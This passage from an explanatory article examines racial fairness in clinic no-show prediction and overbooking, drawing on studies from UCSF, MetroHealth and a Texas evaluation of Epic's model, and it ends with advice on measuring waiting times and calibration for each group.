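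Samorani and colleagues wrote that race-unaware methods fail to achieve both efficiency and fairness. Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the first study, wrote that the race-unaware objective "largely avoids" the trade-off. An 8% gap is much smaller than a 30% gap, but the race-aware objective did better on both efficiency and fairness.

### Should the clinic change the model or the timetable?

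The most obvious remedy is to remove sensitive predictors. In Samorani's data, this narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because a patient's record of missed appointments also differs by race. Removing these predictors also makes the probabilities worse. If the model in the five-patient example could not distinguish the two groups, it would give every patient a 28% risk, and the clinic could no longer identify the patients who most need a reminder call.

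Assigning every patient the same no-show risk is a more drastic change with greater drawbacks. It also doesn't guarantee equal treatment if staff choose the slots themselves. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* notes that schedulers tend to have discretion over the times they offer by phone, and that names and voices can signal a caller's race.

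Changing the objective keeps the accurate probabilities, but a race-aware version needs reliable records of race. In The DEI Shift's *Hidden in the Data*, a podcast episode on bias in medical data, the emergency physician Michelle Lin says busy registrars sometimes assume a patient's race instead of asking. Such errors would direct the program's help to the wrong people. The law is also uncertain. Shanklin and colleagues think US rules are less likely to prohibit using race in scheduling than in diagnosis, but say the answer varies with the use and the jurisdiction.

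Some people object to scheduling by race, whatever its purpose. Shanklin and colleagues answer that ignoring race leaves existing disadvantages in place, and that a program which ignores it can still discriminate through predictors such as postcode and income. Another objection is that reliable attenders may wait longer so that members of a less reliable group wait less. That is a real drawback, as the third timetable shows. But the original timetable doesn't reward patients for turning up, because everyone in the waiting room has turned up, and patients b and c differ on the day only in the no-show risk the model had assigned them.

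A clinic could also protect individuals without using group data. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) proposes giving each customer a limit on their worst-case wait in advance, and describes related methods that limit each person's expected wait or chance of delay. Such a guarantee can help prevent very long waits, but it may not narrow a gap in waits between groups. Nobody can wait more than half an hour in any of the three five-patient timetables, so a 30-minute guarantee would permit all three.

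Alternatively, the extra patient, e, could accept a possible wait in exchange for an earlier date, as the extra patients at the veterans' endoscopy clinic did. The provider could then always see d first, so d would never wait and e would wait 18 minutes on average. Patient c would still face the same delay, so the clinic would need to leave some free time after the shared slot or put another volunteer there.

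### A health system that refused to overbook

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, led by Sara Murray, examined the first version of Epic's no-show model before their health system used it. According to Flagel, the model's inputs included past no-shows, ethnicity, financial class, religion and body mass index. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* summarises the researchers' concern that overbooking on these predictions could systematically divert care from already marginalised people.

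The team rebuilt the model without personal characteristics and concluded that this wasn't enough. A record of missed appointments may reflect a lack of transport, childcare or sick leave. On The DEI Shift, Murray describes a patient who manages to come despite such obstacles but has to share the appointment with someone else. That patient may be "the person who has the greatest need for care". The harm Murray describes is a shorter or more hurried visit. The schedule costs in Samorani's comparison don't include this harm, since they cover only waiting, idle time and overtime.

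UCSF therefore rejected overbooking and used its revised model only for what Becker's Hospital Review calls "patient-positive interventions", such as outreach. No-shows in 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% from the year before, in an uncontrolled comparison. Even if the outreach caused the whole fall, the same reduction at the example clinic would only lower no-shows from 150 to about 137 per 1,000 bookings. The clinic would avoid crowding its least advantaged patients, but most of the appointments lost to no-shows would still go unused while other people waited.

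### Calls and the racial gap at MetroHealth

The randomised study by Tarabichi and colleagues is better evidence that outreach can help the group with more no-shows. It ran at MetroHealth, a safety-net provider in Cleveland, from January to September 2022. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), schedulers rang a random selection of the high-risk adult internal medicine patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who mentioned obstacles. The model didn't use race as a predictor. Flagel reports that the researchers had also checked its calibration separately for Black and White patients before they started.

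Black patients missed 36% of their appointments with the calls and 42% without them. The university's announcement calls this a "36% reduction", but 36% was the no-show rate with the calls. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about 14%. Among all patients it fell by only three points, so it must have fallen less among the others. If Black patients made up half of each group, the rate among everyone else wouldn't have changed.

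Tarabichi told the university that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone, had less access to reliable internet and were less likely to use online patient portals. Automated reminders may therefore not have reached them. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments*, a before-and-after study at a practice for adolescents and young adults, found a similar pattern. Missed appointments fell from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients, with no significant change among White patients. The study had no control group, but its results make it somewhat less likely that the Cleveland finding was due to chance.

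Phone calls don't always prevent no-shows. In *From prediction to practice*, staff at the university hospital tried to call 274 patients at high risk of missing an MRI scan, and 42% didn't answer. The no-show rate was 21.9% among all 274 and 22.0% among the 460 patients in the control group. The test was too small to rule out a fall of five percentage points, but it shows how much outreach depends on reaching people. Patients who answered had a lower no-show rate than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), though people who answer may be more likely to attend anyway.

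Most absences also remained in larger trials. The University of Pennsylvania trial tested an automated call in addition to text messages on 59,994 high-risk patients, and the no-show rate fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Using the predictions only for outreach is safest for patients, and the arthroplasty researchers also recommend it, along with explicit safeguards against punitive uses. A clinic with a long waiting list may still decide to overbook after making its calls, and would then have to choose which patients share slots.

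### Which way Epic's errors ran in Texas

The groups in the five-patient example had correct probabilities. Real models can also be wrong by different amounts for different groups, as the Texas test of Epic's model found. Its predicted absences came to 99% of the actual number overall, but Agovi and colleagues also calculated this ratio, the mean calibration, by race and ethnicity:

| Group | Share of patients | Mean calibration | Predicted risk |
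|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 33.7% | 1.01 | About right on average |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 30.5% | 0.86 | Too low |
| Non-Hispanic White | 23.2% | 1.05 | Slightly too high |
| Non-Hispanic, additional groups | 12.6% | 1.27 | Too high |

The model predicted 86 no-shows for every 100 appointments that Black patients missed, and 127 for every 100 that patients in the additional groups missed. These errors largely cancel out in the overall figure.

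Who loses from an error depends on how the clinic uses the prediction. If it double-books the patients with the highest predicted risk, the underestimate puts fewer Black patients into shared slots than accurate predictions would. Patients in the additional groups share slots too often, with people who are more likely to come than the scheduler thinks. If the clinic uses the predictions to choose whom to call, the harm is reversed. Some Black patients whose real risk is above the threshold get no call, while some patients in the additional groups get an unnecessary one. Agovi and colleagues warn of such missed outreach.

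For the additional groups, the model also barely distinguished patients who would miss their appointments from those who would attend. The AUC was 0.53 and the calibration slope 0.18. If one patient's predicted odds of a no-show were four times another's, the actual odds would have been only about 1.3 times as high. Correcting the average prediction for these patients would fix the expected number of no-shows but wouldn't help a clinic choose whom to double-book. The category combines Asian, American Indian, Pacific Islander and mixed-race patients with everyone whose race and ethnicity weren't recorded, so a single correction may not suit any of them.

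### Calibration and waiting, group by group

A clinic that overbooks should therefore extend its regular checks of expected absences and calibration slope to each racial group. The Pennsylvania results suggest checking by insurance and language too. For a small group, it may take several years of bookings to distinguish a gap of one or two points from chance. The work of McDermott and colleagues also suggests that precision-recall area is a poor way to choose a model when the groups' base rates differ widely.

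Calibration does not measure who waits, so the clinic also has to measure each group's waiting time, in minutes, among the patients who came. Counting absent patients as zero waits would understate the gap between the groups, because the group with more no-shows would contribute more zeros. In the first five-patient timetable, the averages would become 5.8 and 2.9 minutes, and the higher-risk group would appear to wait twice as long as the other instead of three times as long.

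With about 500 attenders from each group and waits like those in that timetable, a clinic could estimate the gap to within roughly a minute and a half. It should measure each wait from the appointment time, or from the patient's arrival if that is later, so that time spent waiting because a patient came early isn't counted. It should count patients who leave before the provider sees them as attenders and include the time they waited, because omitting them would remove some of the longest waits.
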